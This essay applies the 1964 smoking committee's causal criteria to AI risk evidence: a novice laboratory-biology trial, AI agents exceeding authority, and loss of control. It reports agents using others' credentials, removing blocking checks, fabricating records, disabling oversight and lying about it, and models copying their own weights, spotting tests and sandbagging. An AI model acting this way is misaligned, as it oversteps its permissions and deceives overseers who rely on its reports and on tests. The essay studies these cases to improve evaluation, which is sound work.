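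The European Union has tried a different approach for the sake of speed. Its Scientific Panel, which advises on enforcing the EU's AI law, has up to 60 independent experts who can issue formal alerts about systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Its members started only in June 2026, so it is too early to judge how well this works. A group like this could watch for new dangers from month to month, while a panel of outsiders could spend a year on the few questions where governments most need a verdict that both sides will accept.

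## Whether the committee's method of judging evidence works for AI risk

The 1964 committee had to decide what had caused deaths that had already occurred. The seven prospective studies it reviewed alone included 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers. Much of the worry about AI concerns events that have never happened, and for those events a panel has no association between an exposure and a harm to judge.

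The kind of evidence available varies between AI risks. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, but they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for dangers that might come from future systems.

How well the committee's method works therefore depends on the claim. The three claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to test: that AI helps novices do laboratory biology, that AI agents exceed their authority, and that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results. For each claim, a panel can ask, as the committee did, whether each study is valid, whether its authors interpreted it correctly, and what to conclude overall. It can then try to apply the committee's five criteria.

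### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

AI systems do very well on written tests of biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. People worry that such a system could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but a beginner who gets good answers from it may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

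Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no technical instruction. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

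The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, one of which was growing human cells in culture.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Chance of a result this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 | 76% |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 6% |
| Cell culture, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 2.5% |

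The trial was well designed. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The researchers disclose that an AI industry consortium helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

The trial's weakness is that very few participants completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to do so. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial like this would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

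Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. But the 95 percent interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Their conclusion depends more on a second analysis, which combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing than the registered one.

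Random assignment changes the purpose of the criteria. The committee needed a large ratio because some hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers could have explained a small one. In this trial, chance decided who got AI, so even a ratio of 1.4 would be good evidence of a cause if a larger trial measured it precisely. We would then use strength to judge how much the effect matters rather than whether it is real. The order of events is also clear, because the participants who got AI had it before they started the tasks. Specificity is hardly relevant, because a general-purpose tool could easily help with many kinds of work.

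The evidence on consistency is limited. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which AI substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for steps towards a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes another study of novices, with 57 participants, but they did all their tasks on computers, so it cannot show whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

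The evidence is only partly coherent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The results roughly match the quality of the models' help, which included usable instructions for growing cells but often the wrong DNA sequences for another task. However, participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture. This counter-evidence is weaker than it seems, because the amount of use was not randomised and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

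Even a clear result would cover only some of the steps toward an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and never required them to combine the tasks into one project. A panel could use the trial to judge whether AI makes beginners more capable, but it would need very different evidence to judge how likely an attack is.

### Whether AI agents exceed their authority

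An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Developers have disclosed cases in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists several that OpenAI found in its audits. Models had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. In an earlier case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent also turned off security alerts.

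The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the agents became focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it.

A panel doesn't need the five criteria to conclude that AI agents can take unauthorised actions. One well-documented case is enough, just as one patient is enough to show that a disease exists. The panel mainly has to check that the records are genuine and that the action was unauthorised. The second point is debatable in the Slack case, because the agent read a vague instruction too broadly, as a new employee might have done.

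The criteria become useful if the claim is more general, for instance that the way developers train agents makes them overstep:

- **Consistency** applies in part. The behaviour has appeared in audits, in ordinary work and in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models that had been told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But many of the disclosed cases involve one company's models, and that company chose which cases to disclose.
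- **Strength** is mostly missing, because a list of incidents has no denominator. Ten incidents in a thousand tasks would be alarming, and ten in a billion would not. A panel would also need a comparison group, such as human contractors doing the same work with the same access.
- **Specificity** would require showing that ordinary software and badly written instructions don't produce the same failures.
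- **Temporal relationship** is easy to establish for a single incident, since computer logs record when the instruction arrived and when the agent acted.
- **Coherence** is fairly good. Developers reward agents in training for finishing tasks, so an agent that removes an obstructive check is doing roughly what one would expect. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

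The closest thing to a denominator is an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable moments of real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the test alone would have made the agents look more reckless than they were in real use.

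This resembles a prospective study because it counts what agents did in ordinary use, but the match between test cases and real ones was only approximate. The developer also owns the records, so an outside panel could not repeat the count without its cooperation. Hammond also gave the 1964 committee unpublished data, but unlike the developer, he was not selling the product under study.

### Whether AI could escape human control

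Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider that implausible.

Four of the committee's criteria (consistency, strength, specificity and temporal relationship) are of almost no use for judging AI risk. They all describe an observed link between an exposure and an outcome, and nobody has observed the outcome feared from advanced AI. There is also no second world without advanced AI to use as a comparison group, as studies of smoking used non-smokers.

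The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If capable agents had been in use for three years without a catastrophe, we could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 63 percent a year. At that risk, the chance of getting through all three years would be about 5 percent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). A hundred years without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 3 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that the systems stay the same, but the concern is about systems more capable than today's.

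Coherence, the remaining criterion, is the loosest of the five. A panel can make it stricter by dividing the scenario into parts and looking for evidence on each. For example, Bengio and colleagues say AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gave them the opportunity.

Researchers have some evidence of what AI models can do. In one laboratory study, a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model works), and it copied them to new servers. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on tasks they would have to complete to copy themselves without help. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps varied. Bengio and colleagues also note that agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass identity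 checks. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so newer systems may do better.

In February 2026, Bengio told an interviewer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). He was referring to early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. These could contribute to a loss of control, but evidence that they exist is much weaker evidence that the whole scenario will happen.

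Readers with the same evidence on the separate conditions can also disagree widely about the overall risk. In an invented example, one reader puts the chance that AI systems will acquire the necessary capabilities at 90 percent, the chance that they would then act against human control at 50 percent, and the chance that they would have the access to succeed at 50 percent. Multiplying these gives 22.5 percent. A second reader chooses 50, 2 and 10 percent and gets 0.1 percent. Both have read the same experiments, but those experiments tested weaker systems than the ones the readers are trying to predict.

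Engineers deal with a similar problem when they assess accidents that have never happened. They measure how often each part of a machine fails, then calculate how often enough parts would fail together to cause an accident. A panel could in principle do this for AI, but Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The panel would therefore lack the failure rates it needed.

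Opportunity is the easiest condition to assess, because people decide what access an AI system gets. A panel could find out which agents can spend money, write to critical software or run without supervision. It could report growth in this access without predicting anything.

### How the Safety Report words its findings

The table compares paraphrases of the 2026 AI Safety Report with wording based on the grades that Surgeon General's reports have used since 2004.

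| Claim | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Wording based on the 2004 grades |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices in the laboratory | Evidence of real-world help is mixed, and larger studies are needed | Suggestive that mid-2025 models help with some tasks; inadequate to judge whether they help novices complete the whole sequence |
| Agents exceed their authority | Models have evaded oversight in rudimentary ways in laboratory settings, but not consistently in deployment | Sufficient to conclude that agents have done so in tests and in ordinary use; inadequate to estimate how often |
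| AI could escape human control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities; experts disagree greatly about the future | Inadequate to infer that it will or will not happen |

The wording on agents differs most, mainly because the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's later disclosures came after the AI Safety Report. A finding on AI should therefore name the models and the date, as Hong and colleagues do by putting "Mid-2025" in their title. A date is especially important for the sentence that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, because readers will take "current" to mean the systems that exist when they read it.

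The reports have usually described the risk of losing control of AI by saying that experts disagree about it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, called the probability "particularly contested". These descriptions are accurate, but they don't show whether the evidence is poor or some people refuse to accept good evidence, and the link between smoking and lung cancer was contested in 1958 too. The interim report did warn that expert opinion "cannot replace research". The 2026 edition is clearer, because its section on evidence gaps describes the evidence as insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control.

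Another common phrase is that developers "could not rule out" a danger. Bengio and colleagues use versions of it to explain why several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop weapons. This can be a good reason for a precaution, but it is a poor way to word a finding, because it is true of almost any effect that nobody has studied well. The main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out a large benefit from AI or a large drawback. A panel would tell its readers more by giving the largest effect that the evidence leaves open, which for a typical task in that trial was an increase of about 2.6 times.

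Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a similar warning in its *Preliminary Report*. Neither group tells governments which mistake to prefer.

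The 1964 committee called the causal role of smoking in coronary disease unproven but thought it more prudent to assume one. That was easier to justify than a similar judgment about AI would be. The committee had counted thousands of excess deaths, and nobody's health would have suffered if people had given up cigarettes unnecessarily. Restrictions on AI in biology could hold back medical research, and the size of the danger they would prevent is much less certain. A panel could still recommend precautions, but it would have to estimate both the harm the restrictions might do and the harm they might prevent, and criteria for judging causation are not enough for that.

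### Experiments that nobody could run on smokers

One reason for less pessimism is that researchers can experiment on AI systems directly, which they could not do with smokers. They can run the same model thousands of times under two sets of instructions that differ by one sentence. In 1964 the ideal answer to Fisher would have been a study of many pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smoked. Copies of a model allow the same kind of comparison, and researchers can run as many as their computing budget allows.

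Hsu and Arnesen used this advantage to investigate why models did worse in the safety test than in real use. According to Infobae, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and 5 to 24 percent of the real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

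This was only an association, and some unknown feature of the cases could have affected both the guess and the behaviour. So Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment in which they changed what they told the model. Telling it that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective substantially improved its performance, and telling it the wrong one substantially worsened it. They could settle in one experiment the kind of question that Fisher and his critics had argued about for years.

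But such results may not last. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, and AI companies had released many more by the time the results appeared six months later. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a more extreme example. peralice had recently found that models hardly changed their behaviour when told they were being tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for instance, took forbidden shortcuts in 57 percent of runs without such a notice and 53 percent with it. Four days after publishing that finding, peralice had results from Fable 5.2, whose rate fell from 34 to 7 percent with the notice. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how quickly a generalisation about AI models can fail.

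The second problem is that models may behave differently when they are tested. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told about the test, so its test results could be too reassuring. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in tests than in use, so their test results were too alarming. A panel therefore cannot assume that test results always err in the same direction.

The problem is probably growing. According to Infobae, OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic has warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because someone told it to or because it would then be monitored less.

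The committee calculated how wrong the mortality ratio could be under unfavourable assumptions about the men who did not answer their questionnaires. A panel could use the same method to partly address the problem of AI models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, or 1 percent, and shows signs of recognising the test in 800. If it behaved well in all 800 only because it recognised the test, the 10 failures came from the other 200 runs, and the rate in real use could be 5 percent.

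That calculation depends on knowing how often the model recognised the test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If the model in the example had recognised the test in 980 runs, the 10 failures would have come from the other 20, and the failure rate in real use could be 50 percent. The committee could check its assumptions against men who had replied late. For AI, the best equivalent is to compare tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and to repeat the comparison for every new model.
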